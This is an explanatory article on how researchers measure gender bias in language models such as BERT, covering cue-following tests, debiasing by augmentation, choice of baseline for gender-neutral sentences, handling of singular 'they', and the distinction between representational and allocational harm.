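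They collected news sentences that contained "he" or "she" and one of their 60 job titles, added a gender-swapped copy of each, and continued training for 200 passes over the resulting set of more than 6,000 sentences. They did the same separately for "his" and "her" and for first names. BERT-base's score for "he" and "she" fell from 1.27 to 0.08, or a typical ratio of about 1.06 to 1. For "his" and "her" it fell from 2.51 to 0.36, or about 1.3 to 1.

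These are large improvements, but the training sentences contained the same 60 job titles as the test. The scores don't show whether the models also became more neutral about other jobs, or in sentences that don't mention a job.

The study also didn't test for lost gender knowledge. MALoR can't detect this loss because none of its test sentences contains a cue to the person's gender. To check that the models still worked, Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned them to classify film reviews as positive or negative. BERT-base's accuracy was 92.3% before debiasing and 92.4% after. This task requires little gender knowledge, so a model could lose all of it and still pass the check.

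Hossain and colleagues' debiased models may have lost some gender knowledge, since augmentation cut BERT-base's GSS by 24 points in the DiFair experiments. Hossain and colleagues trained on far less text and a narrower set of sentences, which might have done less damage or more. Testing their models on sentences with gender cues, and recording whether each answer had the right gender, would show whether they lost any.

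## Do models override the gender cues they are given?

A model that predicts "she" for a nurse may be repeating a stereotype. If the text has already called the nurse "she", the same prediction is correct, but it is unclear whether the model followed the pronoun or would have predicted "she" for any nurse. To find out, a tester has to change the earlier pronoun and check whether the prediction changes.

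### One job in three contexts

The test needs at least three versions of a sentence. One has no gender cue, one has a cue that agrees with the stereotype, and one has a cue that contradicts it. For a plumber, they could be:

- No cue: "The plumber packed up the tools, and then [MASK] left."
- Agreeing cue: "The plumber packed up his tools, and then [MASK] left."
- Contradicting cue: "The plumber packed up her tools, and then [MASK] left."

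The table gives invented probabilities of "he" for three models, assuming that the remaining probability goes to "she". The last column is the probability after "his tools" minus the probability after "her tools".

| Invented model | No cue | "his tools" | "her tools" | Effect of the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows cues and has no default | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| Has a default that yields to cues | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.92 |
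| Ignores cues | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.04 |

A test with only neutral sentences can't distinguish a default that yields to cues from one that doesn't, because both models give "he" 85%. The sentence with "his tools" doesn't help either, since all three models get it right. Only "her tools" exposes the model that ignores cues. (DiFair's gender-specific score, which ignores the direction of the preference, would give this model a respectable 0.70.)

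Repeating the test with a job that people associate with women, such as nursing, would also help distinguish two ways a model could ignore cues. It might predict "he" for nurses too, which would be a general male default, or "she" for every nurse, which would be a stereotype about the job.

### Counting only the pairs that come out right both ways

Translation into Italian makes this kind of test easy to run, because the translator usually has to choose a masculine or feminine form for a person's job. In an example from *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (Manna, Alishahi and colleagues, 2025), the English sentence referred to a housekeeper as "he", but ChatGPT used the feminine "la governante" in its translation.

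They define gender bias as a model's tendency to "default to learned statistical associations rather than systematically relying on contextual information" when it works out someone's gender. To measure it, they use pairs of English sentences that differ only in the pronoun. For example, a librarian is "she" in one sentence and "he" in the other. Their measure, *minimal pair accuracy*, is the share of pairs in which the model gets the gender of the job title right in both sentences.

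Translating both sentences of a minimal pair with the right gender is much harder than getting single sentences right. On the standard test, the translation model OPUS-MT gave the right gender in 43% of sentences but got only 6% of pairs right. NLLB-200 scored 57% on sentences and 30% on pairs, and mBART scored 61% and 38%. Tossing a coin for each sentence would get 25% of the pairs right, so OPUS-MT did worse than chance, probably because it tended to keep the masculine form whatever the pronoun.

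The failures mostly affected women. When the pronoun contradicted the stereotype, mBART was right for 72% of the men but only 36% of the women. None of the three models produced the feminine "la meccanica" for a female mechanic.

This definition of bias differs from the one that Zakizadeh and colleagues use for DiFair, which is about consistently favoring one gender whatever the cues. The two definitions give different verdicts on some simple cases:

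| Invented model | DiFair's definition | Manna and colleagues' definition |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts "he" for everyone, whatever the cue | Biased | Biased |
| Predicts "he" for plumbers and "she" for nurses, whatever the cue | Not clearly biased, since it favors neither gender overall | Biased |
| Predicts "he" without a cue, but follows every cue | Not biased by the definition, but loses points for neutrality | Not covered |
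| Picks a pronoun at random, whatever the cue | Not biased, but lacks gender knowledge | Not biased |

The second row shows the main advantage of Manna and colleagues' definition. A model that calls every nurse "she" and every plumber "he" disregards the gender cues in the text, even if its errors balance out. The third row shows the drawback. Their 2025 paper leaves out sentences without a cue, so it can't measure the model's default assumption, which the cues have to overcome.

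In a follow-up, *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) replaced the gendered pronouns with "they" and recorded how often the models made the Italian job title masculine. They tested Llama 2, a general-purpose decoder with 7 billion parameters, and two models built from it. TowerBase is Llama 2 with further training on translations and other text, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase trained to follow translation instructions.

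| Model | Masculine when there is no cue | Right for "she" in a female-typed job | Right for "she" in a male-typed job | Minimal pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 85.3% | 39.5% | 9.9% | 13.1% |
| TowerBase | 85.6% | 41.9% | 8.4% | 12.3% |
| TowerInstruct | 75.2% | 65.4% | 40.9% | 36.7% |

Instruction training lowered the masculine default by only ten points but nearly tripled minimal pair accuracy, so a model can become much better at following cues while keeping most of its default. However, accuracy for men in female-typed jobs fell from 64.7% to 58.4%. Some of the masculine default may reflect Italian grammar, which traditionally uses the masculine form for a person of unknown gender.

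Manna and colleagues also measured attention, the weight that a model gives to one word while processing another. The weight on "she" rose most between Llama 2 and TowerBase, but the translations improved only with TowerInstruct. A model may therefore register a cue without using it. However, the evidence is correlational and comes only from pairs that the models translated correctly.

### A Dutch BERT that disregards the subject

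Klein and colleagues use the same definition of bias but studied a masked language model instead of a translation system. They trained a BERT from scratch on 508 Dutch books, which contain about 26 million words, less than 1% of the text used for the original BERT. Training their own model let them control the text and examine the network at every stage.

They looked at the model's vectors instead of its predictions, in four steps:

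1. They collected the final-layer vectors of about 10,000 occurrences of gendered words, such as "koning" (king) and "koningin" (queen).
2. They trained a linear classifier to separate the male words from the female ones. It was about 92% accurate on words left out of its training. The classifier's weights, w, define a gender direction in the space of vectors.
3. They wrote 5,148 sentences of the form "De vrouw is een directeur" ("The woman is a director"), varying the person and the job.
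4. For each sentence, they took the vector x of the job title and computed w·x. A positive score put the title on the male side and a negative score on the female side. The result counted as correct if the side matched the subject of the sentence.

A job counted as female-typed if women held more than half of such jobs in the Netherlands. This division is coarse because it puts artists (41% women) in the same group as metalworkers (3%).

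Accuracy was 82.5% when the subject matched the stereotype and 43.7% when it did not. For women in male-typed jobs, accuracy depended almost entirely on the form of the title. It was 9% with an unmarked title such as "directeur", which can refer to anyone, and 83% with a female suffix, as in "directrice".

The effect of the subject is easier to see if we convert the accuracies into the share of titles that landed on the male side:

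| Job title | Subject is a man | Subject is a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Male-typed, unmarked ("directeur") | 93% | 91% |
| Female-typed, unmarked ("verpleger", nurse) | 40% | 40% |
| Male-typed, female suffix ("directrice") | – | 17% |
| Female-typed, female suffix ("verpleegster") | – | 3% |

(The blank cells would be ungrammatical, as in "The man is a directrice".)

For unmarked titles, changing the subject from a man to a woman made a two-point difference for male-typed jobs and none for female-typed jobs. These results are very close to those of the invented model that ignores cues. The 82.5% accuracy on stereotyped sentences is therefore poor evidence that the model understood them, because a model using only the job title would have scored almost the same.

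The table also qualifies two of Klein and colleagues' conclusions. They report that unmarked titles default to male, but the default depends heavily on the job, since 60% of the female-typed ones landed on the female side even when the subject was a man. They also report that reversing the stereotype reduces accuracy more for men (by 53 points) than for women (by 32 points), but the figures for women include titles with a female suffix. With unmarked titles only, accuracy for women falls from 60% to 9%, a drop of 51 points, which is nearly the same as for men.

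### How far the Dutch result reaches

The most serious limitation is that the experiment measures the vector of the job title, not a masked prediction. If the sentence continued "De vrouw is een directeur en [MASK]…", the model could predict "zij" ("she") directly from "vrouw", even if the vector for "directeur" stayed on the male side. The title's vector also probably changes little with context, because BERT uses the final vector at each position to predict the word there. In an unmasked sentence, this vector may therefore mostly encode "directeur" itself. Klein and colleagues limit their conclusions to the model's internal representations, and the result matters most for systems that use word vectors directly, such as those that match job titles.

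Dutch also complicates the result because its unmarked job titles are historically male, and writers often use a suffixed form for a woman. If books call women "directrice", then "directeur" will mostly refer to men, and its male-leaning vector partly reflects real usage. Bartl and colleagues found a similar effect of grammar in German. Dutch usage explains the male default, but not why "De vrouw" ("the woman") doesn't shift it.

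The gender direction also mixes grammar with stereotypes, as Klein and colleagues acknowledge. The classifier learned from words such as "koningin" (queen) and "prinses" (princess), whose endings also occur in the feminine job titles "kokkin" (cook) and "kunstenares" (artist). Spelling may therefore explain some of the suffixes' strong effect.

The boundary between the two sides may also be misplaced, because the printed formula for scoring job titles leaves out the classifier's intercept, a constant that helps to determine where "male" begins. If the code also leaves it out, some titles may be on the wrong side. This matters less for the effect of the subject, because the boundary runs through the middle of the female-typed titles, with 40% of them on the male side. A subject that moved the vectors much should therefore have pushed some of these titles across.

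Finally, the model is small. Its final loss of 2.23 corresponds to a probability of about 11% for the right word. A model trained on a hundred times more text might make better use of a sentence's subject, and the English BERT may not behave the same way.

### When the model has to produce the pronoun

*Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (Gautam and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence on English masked models by testing whether models reuse a pronoun the text has already introduced. In an example of the task from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), a technician "thought that he had been having a bad day", and the model must fill the gap in "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair".

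All the models, including RoBERTa-large, were good at following a pronoun even when the job title suggested the other gender. Their accuracy was highest for "he", followed by "she", singular "they" and the newer pronoun "xe", in that order.

Gautam and colleagues then added a sentence about someone else with a different pronoun, such as "The customer felt energetic; she had slept deeply." This one sentence cut the models' accuracy by 34%, while people made almost no errors. When a text contains only one pronoun, a model can succeed by copying it without connecting it to the technician, which may largely explain the high scores on the easier version.

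The same may be true of DiFair, where most models scored highest on sentences with a pronoun as the cue. A stronger version of the three-context test would include a second person of the other gender. A model that repeats the nearest pronoun would then fail, even if it had no stereotypes. Gautam and colleagues analysed models' errors to try to separate such distraction from stereotyping, and found that encoders and decoders err in fundamentally different ways.

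### How a default develops during training

A model that has a default must have learned it from its training text at some point. In *The Birth of Bias*, van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) followed this process in an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. They trained it for 40 passes over about 90 million words of English Wikipedia and saved copies along the way.

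They describe three phases. In the *formation phase*, roughly the first 30% of the first pass, the network went through different ways of representing gender. In the *consolidation phase*, it concentrated gender in one of the numbers that make up each word's vector. After about four passes, a classifier could use this number alone to identify a word's gender with 90% accuracy. In the *specialization phase*, which began after about three passes, the gender signals became stronger.

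The associations with jobs changed too. Early on, the best predictor of a job's gender score was how often the word appeared. Later, the scores correlated with the proportions of women and men in US jobs, at about 0.4. "Nurse" became associated with women earlier than "receptionist", perhaps because it appeared 783 times in the text and "receptionist" only 66 times.

The representations of male and female words also developed differently. The one dominant number mainly distinguished female words from everything else, while information about male words was spread across the rest of the vector. Van der Wal and colleagues see this as a sign that male is the default and that the network rates a female word as more likely only when given explicit evidence. This asymmetry also affects debiasing. When they removed the main gender direction from the input vectors once, the female associations of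 jobs became much weaker, but the male associations grew slightly stronger. It took further rounds of removal to reduce both.

Klein and colleagues found a less concentrated pattern in their Dutch BERT. A classifier using the best single number identified gender with 77% accuracy, but removing that number made almost no difference to a classifier that used all the others. They also report that male information is more widely spread than female information, because classifiers based on single numbers recognized male words far more reliably. This is weak evidence, because a classifier with no useful information tends to put every word in the larger group. Their sample had slightly more male words (5,170 against 4,798), so such a classifier would recognize all the male words.

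### Which gender do models prefer in other languages?

Kaneko, Imankulova and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Bias in Masked Language Models for Multiple Languages*, tested whether models in eight languages preferred male or female sentences. To avoid writing new test sentences for each language, they used existing translations of English talks and news. They labeled each translation male or female if the English sentence contained a gendered word such as "he" or "mother". They then compared every male sentence with every female one, giving more weight to similar pairs, and calculated how often the model gave the male sentence a higher likelihood.

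All eight models scored slightly above 50%, which indicates a male preference. On the talks, the scores ranged from 51.4% for Spanish to 55.7% for Arabic. On the news, the scores for Japanese, Russian and Indonesian did not differ significantly from 50%.

These small preferences were not robust. Yu, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Favorite Gender, MLM?*, repeated the method on all the suitable sentences from the talks, instead of the smaller sample that Kaneko and colleagues had used. In the four languages included in both studies, the preference switched from male to female.

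Yu and colleagues also object that two sentences about different things can differ in likelihood for reasons unrelated to gender. They tried three alternatives. The first swaps a gendered word for its counterpart, such as "waitress" for "waiter", and compares the two sentences. The second does the same with the male and female words to which the model assigns the highest probability. The third compares the probabilities of those two words directly. In the table, a score above 50 indicates a male preference.

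| Language | Original sample | All sentences | Swapped words | Model's own words | Word probabilities | Share of male sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 52.1 | 50.4 | 45.5 | 75.2 | 62.8 |
| Chinese | 52.9 | 46.7 | 46.4 | 53.2 | 89.6 | 63.7 |
| German | 54.7 | 45.8 | 52.3 | 55.4 | 44.7 | 48.9 |
| Portuguese | 53.1 | 46.7 | 51.8 | 61.0 | 73.4 | 65.9 |
| Spanish | 51.4 | 48.5 | 41.7 | 50.7 | 72.3 | 66.3 |

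No language shows a consistent gender preference across all the columns. English BERT leans female on one measure and strongly male on another, even though both use the same collection of talks. Some scores are also too close to 50 to show much of a preference.

The word probabilities are the nearest equivalent to predicting a masked pronoun, and they favor male words in every language except German. German may differ because the word list omits both "sie", which can mean "she" or the formal "you", and its male counterpart. Yu and colleagues distrust this measure because it follows the share of male sentences in the talks. But gender knowledge could explain part of that pattern. If a sentence about a man contains other gender cues, a good model should prefer the male word, and a collection with more such sentences will produce a higher score. The test doesn't separate sentences with cues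 from those without, so it can't show how much of the male preference is a default.

### Different wording, different bias

Kaneko and colleagues also compared natural sentences with templates. One Japanese model scored 52.7% on human translations of the CrowS-Pairs gender items but 88.3% on templates such as "He is a doctor". They conclude that artificial templates exaggerate bias. However, the two sets also differ in content, since the templates are all about jobs, and this may explain part of the gap. The gap is still a reason for caution about the Dutch experiment, which used a single short template.

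Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, varied the wording more systematically, using six chat models. They asked about people with attributes such as long hair or a moustache, and changed whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it gave an instruction. One version began "The word that immediately comes to mind when I hear…", and another replaced "the word" with "the gendered pronoun".

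They compared the models' relative preferences for "he", "she" and "they" under two wordings with this formula:

shift = ½ × Σ |P₁(pronoun) − P₂(pronoun)|

A shift of 0 means the preferences are identical, and a shift of 1 means they don't overlap at all. Most models averaged about 0.5. Prompts that resembled a gender-bias test made "he" less likely and "they" more likely, while the effect on "she" varied between models. When Gao and Kreiss made gender more prominent in two published bias tests, the scores changed significantly and sometimes reversed direction.

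Gao and Kreiss suggest that the models have learned that texts about gender bias use pronouns differently from other texts. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the models realize they are being tested, which the results don't show. Asking for a "gendered pronoun" also changes the question, so a different answer is not surprising.

Masked models such as BERT are not trained to follow instructions, so these shifts may differ in size for them. But they are sensitive to wording in other ways. For example, Hossain and colleagues found a stronger male lean for "his" and "her".

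Testers using the three-context test should write each item in several ways and change only the cue within each version. The probability of "he" in any one sentence depends partly on the wording, but the wording is much less likely to explain a difference between two sentences that are identical except for "his" and "her".

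## What should a model predict when the text gives no gender?

The sentence "The manager said that [MASK] would be late" has no gender cue to determine the right pronoun, so the tester has to choose a standard for what the model should predict. Researchers compare the model's predictions with an even split between the genders, the share of women and men among real managers, or how often the training text refers to managers as female or male. The same prediction can be fair by one standard and biased by another.

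### Three standards for one manager

The simplest argument for predicting an even split is that the sentence contains no evidence for either gender. In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025) use a 50:50 baseline because nobody knows the true distribution of emotions by gender, and because the baseline is clear and consistent across categories. They describe it as a measurement framework, not a claim about how women and men feel. Their first reason doesn't apply to jobs, because governments publish employment figures by gender.

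Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) make a better argument about jobs in *Who Should Be Generated?*, a study of characters invented by text generators. An invented manager has no real gender, so no single output can be wrong. Over many outputs, however, a model determines which kinds of people appear in the role. They argue that everyone in the society the prompt names should count equally unless someone can justify a distinction. For the United States, this gives a target of 49.8% women for every job, almost an even split.

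The population standard makes the most sense when the text is about a real person. If 38.5% of managers are women, a model minimizes its average loss by giving "she" a probability of 38.5%. Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2023), in *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data*, argue that official statistics are a reliable ground truth and that a realistic description of society already contains gender disparities. Bartl and colleagues also compared BERT with workforce data.

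The figure depends on the source. Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, give 38.5% for US managers. The paper that introduced WinoBias, a similar test, is also titled *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018) and gives 43%. Zheng and colleagues raise the deeper objection that even accurate data need to be justified as a standard. The makeup of a workforce partly reflects barriers to training, hiring and promotion. Reproducing it is a sensible goal for a simulation of the labor market, but anyone who adopts that goal for another use has to defend it.

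The third standard judges the model by the task it learned, which is to predict text. It can also separate inherited bias from added bias. If 5% of the managers in the training text are women and the model gives "she" a probability of 5%, the imbalance comes from the data. If the model gives "she" 1%, training has amplified the imbalance. But a model can count as fair under this standard while copying any imbalance in the text, and that imbalance can be large. Rudinger and colleagues used gender counts from web news (not BERT's training text) in which only 5.18% of mentions of "manager" were female. Across their 60 occupations, the female share was systematically lower in the news than in the workforce.

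The table applies all three standards to three possible predictions, counting only the probability that goes to "he" or "she".

| Share given to "she" | Even split (50%) | US workforce (38.5%) | Web news (5.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Fair | 11.5 points too female | 44.8 points too female |
| 38.5% | 11.5 points too male | Fair | 33.3 points too female |
| 5.2% | 44.8 points too male | 33.3 points too male | Fair |

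A model that gives "she" 38.5% is therefore biased towards men, unbiased or biased towards women, depending on the standard.

Touileb and colleagues scored models on the first two standards. They masked gendered words such as "she" and "the uncle" in sentences about jobs, then checked the resulting split for each job. A split between 45% and 55% matched the equal standard. A split matched the census if it put the job in the same class (mostly female, mostly male or balanced) as the official figures. For US jobs, the smaller BERT matched the equal standard 17.25% of the time and the census 43.29%.

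Touileb and colleagues consider most of the census scores adequate, but their breakdown casts doubt on this. The smaller RoBERTa scored 42.81% on the census standard, all from jobs held mostly by women. The larger RoBERTa had the same results, and a model that leaned female for every job would too. BERT scored only half a point higher, with 39.93 points from female-dominated jobs, so its score is poor evidence that it has learned who does which work.

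A neutrality score is hard to interpret unless the tester states the standard behind it. DiFair uses an even split, so a model that matched the workforce figure for managers would lose 23 points of neutrality on that sentence if all the probability went to "he" and "she".

### Accurate guesses repeated at scale

Suppose a model is well calibrated for managers, so that the 38.5% probability it gives to "she" matches the share of women among the managers in question. A system that writes text still has to choose one word. The table shows what would happen if the system chose "he" or "she" for each of 1,000 managers, 385 women and 615 men, without knowing their gender.

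| How the system chooses | Women given "he" | Men given "she" | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more probable pronoun | 385 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 385 |
| At random, using the model's probabilities | 237 (61.5%) | 237 (38.5%) | 474 |
| At random, 50–50 | 192 (50%) | 308 (50%) | 500 |

A model that always predicts the more probable pronoun for a manager makes the fewest errors, but it never predicts "she", so every error affects a woman. Each guess is reasonable on its own. The objection is that together the guesses leave out the 38.5% of managers who are women. Sampling from the model's probabilities avoids this, although a woman is still more likely than a man to get the wrong pronoun.

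Rudinger and colleagues observed this effect in three older systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to. Women were 38.5% of managers in the labor statistics and 5.18% of those in the news, but the systems never predicted that a manager was female. Rudinger and colleagues explain that the systems must choose a single answer each time, which can turn a difference in percentages into an absolute one.

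Chatbots can also give nearly everyone in an occupation the same gender. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) analyzed over 1.5 million profiles that four models wrote for people in 41 occupations. With DeepSeek and Mistral, every profile for a typical occupation had the same gender. Gemini's profiles varied more, but in 20 of the 41 occupations, more than 90% had the same gender.

The gender a model chooses when the text gives none is not always the stereotypical one. Zheng and colleagues asked each of six recent models 30 times to create a character who is a US chief executive. Depending on the model, 77% to 100% of the characters were women, compared with 33.0% of real chief executives. Developers train chatbots much further than BERT, so these figures don't indicate what a masked model would predict, but they do show that correcting a stereotype can replace one near-uniform answer with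 another.

### Is any sentence neutral?

A sentence can leave someone's gender unspecified and still contain words that make one gender more likely. For example, one of DiFair's neutral sentences is about an advisory editor who started in 1958, and the model's preference might be different if the year were 2008.

Most models became less neutral when Zakizadeh and colleagues gave DiFair's sentences earlier dates. BERT-large was very sensitive to the date, while ALBERT-large was among the least affected. The standard version of DiFair draws its dates from the past hundred years, so a different range would probably have produced different neutrality scores.

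McMilin (2022), in *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models*, tested models on sentences about simply being a child, a teenager or an adult, such as "[MASK] was a teenager, in 1953". Roughly half of all teenagers in any year are girls, so a preference for "he" can't be defended as historically accurate, as it could be in a sentence about an editor in 1850, when few editors were women. McMilin varied the year from 1801 to 2011 and added up the probabilities of the gendered words among each model's top five predictions.

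Female words were more probable for later years, with a correlation of 0.83 for BERT-large and 0.76 for RoBERTa-large. The correlations for male words were much weaker (−0.12 and −0.29), so the rise in female words did not come mainly from a fall in male ones. In sentences such as "In Mali, [MASK] will be an adult", female words were also more probable for countries that rank high on an international index of gender equality.

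McMilin's explanation is that the training data are a selective sample of people. Wikipedia mostly covers people who became well known, which used to be much harder for women. Suppose a country had 1,000 girls and 1,000 boys in both 1850 and 1980, and Wikipedia now has articles about one girl and ten boys from 1850, and four girls and ten boys from 1980. In the population, gender doesn't depend on the year, but among the people with articles, the female share rises from 9% to 29%.

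Year and gender are unrelated in the population, but both affect who gets into the data, so they become related within the data. Statisticians call this *collider bias*. A model trained on that data learns the probability of a pronoun for people who were selected rather than for people in general.

McMilin's causal account rests on assumptions about how the data were generated, but one comparison supports it. RoBERTa's training text includes web pages that Reddit users linked to, while BERT's does not. McMilin added the names of Reddit forums to the test sentences, ordered by their share of female commenters. The correlation between this order and female words was 0.34 for RoBERTa and only 0.05 for BERT. McMilin considers this suggestive and calls for more robust testing.

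These sentences distinguish the three standards more clearly than most. For a teenager in 1850, an even split and the real population both put the probability of "he" at about 50%, so a strong preference for "he" is biased by either standard, but it may be accurate by the training-text standard.

Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text Without Gender-Related Language?*, tried to remove every word associated with a gender. They counted how often each word appears within ten words of "she" and "he" in the Pile, a large collection of training text, and gave it this score:

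δ(w) = PMI(w, "she") − PMI(w, "he")

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. δ is positive when a word is linked more closely to "she" and negative when it is linked more closely to "he".

Belem and colleagues chose 500 words with scores near zero and had ChatGPT write short sentences with them, such as "We appreciate that she's here". They paired each sentence with a copy that used the other pronoun, then removed unnatural pairs and any with a strongly gendered word. Six computer science researchers checked samples and, on average, judged 97% of the sentences neutral. Belem and colleagues also removed examples with strongly gendered words from WinoBias and from Winogender, the test by Rudinger and colleagues.

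A model counted as fair on a pair of sentences if it made neither version more than 1.65 times as probable as the other. On the shortest sentences, the models were fair on 9% to 41% of pairs. For example, 22 of the 28 models gave "We appreciate that he's here" a higher probability than the same sentence with "she". All 28 were text generators, such as Llama 2 and Mistral, so the study provides no direct evidence about BERT or other masked models.

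The direction of the preference varied with the sentences and the model. On the filtered WinoBias and Winogender sentences, which are about people in various occupations, the models strongly favored male pronouns. On the shortest of the new sentences, one large model, MPT-30B, strongly favored female pronouns, while another, Mixtral, strongly favored male ones. Belem and colleagues looked for patterns in the sentences that might explain the preferences, but found nothing obvious.

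Part of the male preference may come from how the researchers defined a neutral word. They expected models to have no preference in these sentences because the words have no strong link to either gender in the training text. But PMI corrects for how common each pronoun is. If "he" is twice as common as "she" overall, a word with a δ of zero also appears near "he" twice as often. A model that reproduced those frequencies would make "he" twice as probable and fail the test. A model that matched the workforce figure for managers would just pass, because 61.5% is only 1.6 times 38.5%. But the correction can't explain why some models favored "she".

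A test sentence is unlikely to be completely neutral, since even a date or a country can shift the prediction. Testers can limit the problem by varying such details and reporting how much the score changes.

### What a "he" or "she" score misses

Every standard so far has treated gender as a choice between two options. DiFair's scores depend only on masculine and feminine words, so the probability of "they" has no direct effect on them. Consider how two invented models might complete the sentence about the manager:

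| Invented model | "he" | "she" | "they" | DiFair's neutrality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never predicts "they" | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Usually predicts "they" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Both get a perfect score, although the first never uses "they", the pronoun of many non-binary people. DiFair's sentences with gender cues would not reveal this omission either, because Zakizadeh and colleagues selected sentences that contained male or female words. None of these sentences tests whether a model keeps using "they" for someone the text has already called "they". A model could therefore follow every male and female cue, split its predictions evenly everywhere else, and still erase non-binary people by never acknowledging them.

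Pronouns are only a rough guide to gender. Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021), in *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, surveyed 19 non-binary people who were familiar with AI. Of these, 84% used "they", 26% "she", 16% "he" and 5% "xe", and nearly a third used more than one set of pronouns. The sample was small and almost entirely white, but it shows that some non-binary people don't use "they". People also use "they" for someone whose gender is unknown, so it is a natural choice in a sentence that gives no gender.

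In *What social attitudes about gender does BERT encode?*, Watson, Beekhuizen and Stevenson (2023) measured how readily BERT predicts "they" for one person. They used an earlier experiment in which 160 Americans rated how natural "they" sounded in sentences such as "My friend said they would be coming late to dinner". Some participants accepted it only after phrases such as "every dentist". Others also accepted it after "my friend" or "the dentist", and the most innovative group accepted it even after "my sister" or a name such as Sophia. Watson and colleagues masked "they" in 335 sentences and calculated its *surprisal*, −log P("they"), which is high when the word is improbable.

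If BERT's predictions resemble a group's judgments, high surprisal should go with low ratings, so a stronger negative correlation means a closer match.

| Participants | Number of people | Correlation with BERT's surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Least innovative in using "they" | 43 | −0.62 |
| Innovative | 89 | −0.57 |
| Most innovative | 16 | −0.38 |
| Low acceptance of non-binary people | 42 | −0.59 |
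| Medium acceptance | 80 | −0.60 |
| High acceptance | 24 | −0.43 |

BERT's predictions were closest to the judgments of people with the most traditional usage and furthest from those of the people most accepting of non-binary identities. The two groups with the weakest correlations are also the smallest, so noisier averages may explain part of the gap. BERT's "they" may also sometimes refer to people outside the sentence. Even so, BERT assigned "they" a lower probability after "my sister" than after "my friend", and a lower probability after "my friend" than after "the dentist", as in the human ratings. Watson and colleagues tested only one version of BERT.

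They found a similar problem with neutral nouns. In sentences such as "Sally is a ___ from Utah", with the options "firefighter", "fireman" and "firewoman", BERT favored masculine forms for women far more than any group of participants did, probably because those forms are more common in text.

Tests based on job prompts have provided less evidence about "they", partly because such tests often exclude the word. Parra (2024), in *UnMASKed*, gave six masked models 700 prompts covering seven fields of work and compared the total probability of "he", "him" and "his" with that of "she", "her" and "hers". Scores range from 0 (female totals consistently higher) to 1 (male totals consistently higher), with 0.5 meaning no difference. BERT scored 1.00 for science and engineering, 0.99 for finance and 0.16 for fashion. It also favored male pronouns in art and design (0.80) and service management (0.91),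 which Parra had classified as stereotypically female, so a general male default probably contributed to the scores.

Parra left out "they" and newer pronouns because a preliminary analysis gave no consistent results. Belem and colleagues dropped "they" because the sentences ChatGPT wrote with it were ungrammatical. Neither decision shows how well the tested models handle "they". *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) included the word in a study of 22 language models. For jobs associated with men, most models strongly favored "he" and rarely used "she" or "they".

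*Do They Understand Them?* (2025) notes that tokenizers often split pronouns such as "xe" into fragments. A test with a single [MASK] lets a masked model predict only one token, so the model can't produce a split pronoun, whatever it has learned about the word.

Adding "they" to a neutrality score again raises the question of which probabilities to count as neutral. Giving "he", "she" and "they" a third each would treat "they" as a third gender, although it can refer to anyone. The official statistics that Touileb and colleagues used record only women and men, so they give no figure for non-binary people. Training text rarely mentions non-binary people, and Dev and colleagues warn of a cycle in which models reproduce this pattern, writers and other models learn from what those models produce, and such mentions become even rarer.

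Testers could at least report the probability of "they" alongside the gap between "he" and "she". They could also add sentences that have already referred to someone as "they", such as "Sam packed up their tools, and then [MASK] left". The correct pronoun is clear from the text in these cases, so testers don't need to choose among the standards.

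## When a skewed prediction is a representational harm, and how that differs from an allocational one

Suppose everyone agreed that a model should give "he" and "she" equal probability for a manager of unknown gender, and it gave "he" 80% in a test. The prediction would be skewed by that standard, but the test wouldn't show whether anyone was worse off as a result. Many researchers call such a skew a representational harm, a term that dates from 2017, but they still disagree about whether it applies to a model's probabilities, its output or the effect of that output on people.

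### The origin of the two terms

Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach distinguished allocational from representational harm in a 2017 conference paper, "The Problem with Bias". Later work such as *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) credits them with the distinction. Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, also presented it in 2017 to about 8,000 people at the NIPS machine learning conference, in a lecture called "The Trouble with Bias".

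In a Microsoft Research podcast (2018), Crawford said the group had analyzed how computer scientists studied bias. Existing papers were mostly about economic damage, so a system counted as biased if it deprived someone of a job, bail or credit. This left out cases where nobody lost a job, such as an image search for "CEO" that returned mostly white men in suits, with a Barbie doll often the first woman shown.

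Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias* reports that in the lecture Crawford tied representational harm to "the subordination of some groups along the lines of identity", which a system can strengthen whether or not anyone loses a resource.

Crawford also used a 2013 study by Latanya Sweeney to link the two kinds of harm. Sweeney found that searching for names that sounded Black brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. The association with crime is a representational harm in itself. If an employer looks up an applicant, sees the advertisement and chooses someone else, an allocational harm follows.

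*A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018) reports that the lecture also included a stronger claim, that representational harm underlies every allocational harm. This is hard to establish. A CV filter that marks down career breaks will rank many mothers lower without portraying women in any way, although one could trace the breaks to beliefs about who should raise children. The distinction between the two harms is useful even if the stronger claim is false.

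### How the two harms differ

| | Allocational harm | Representational harm |
|---|---|---|
| What people lose | A job, a loan, bail or another resource | Respect, recognition or social standing |
| Whom it affects | The people the system makes decisions about | Potentially everyone in the group, including people who never use the system |
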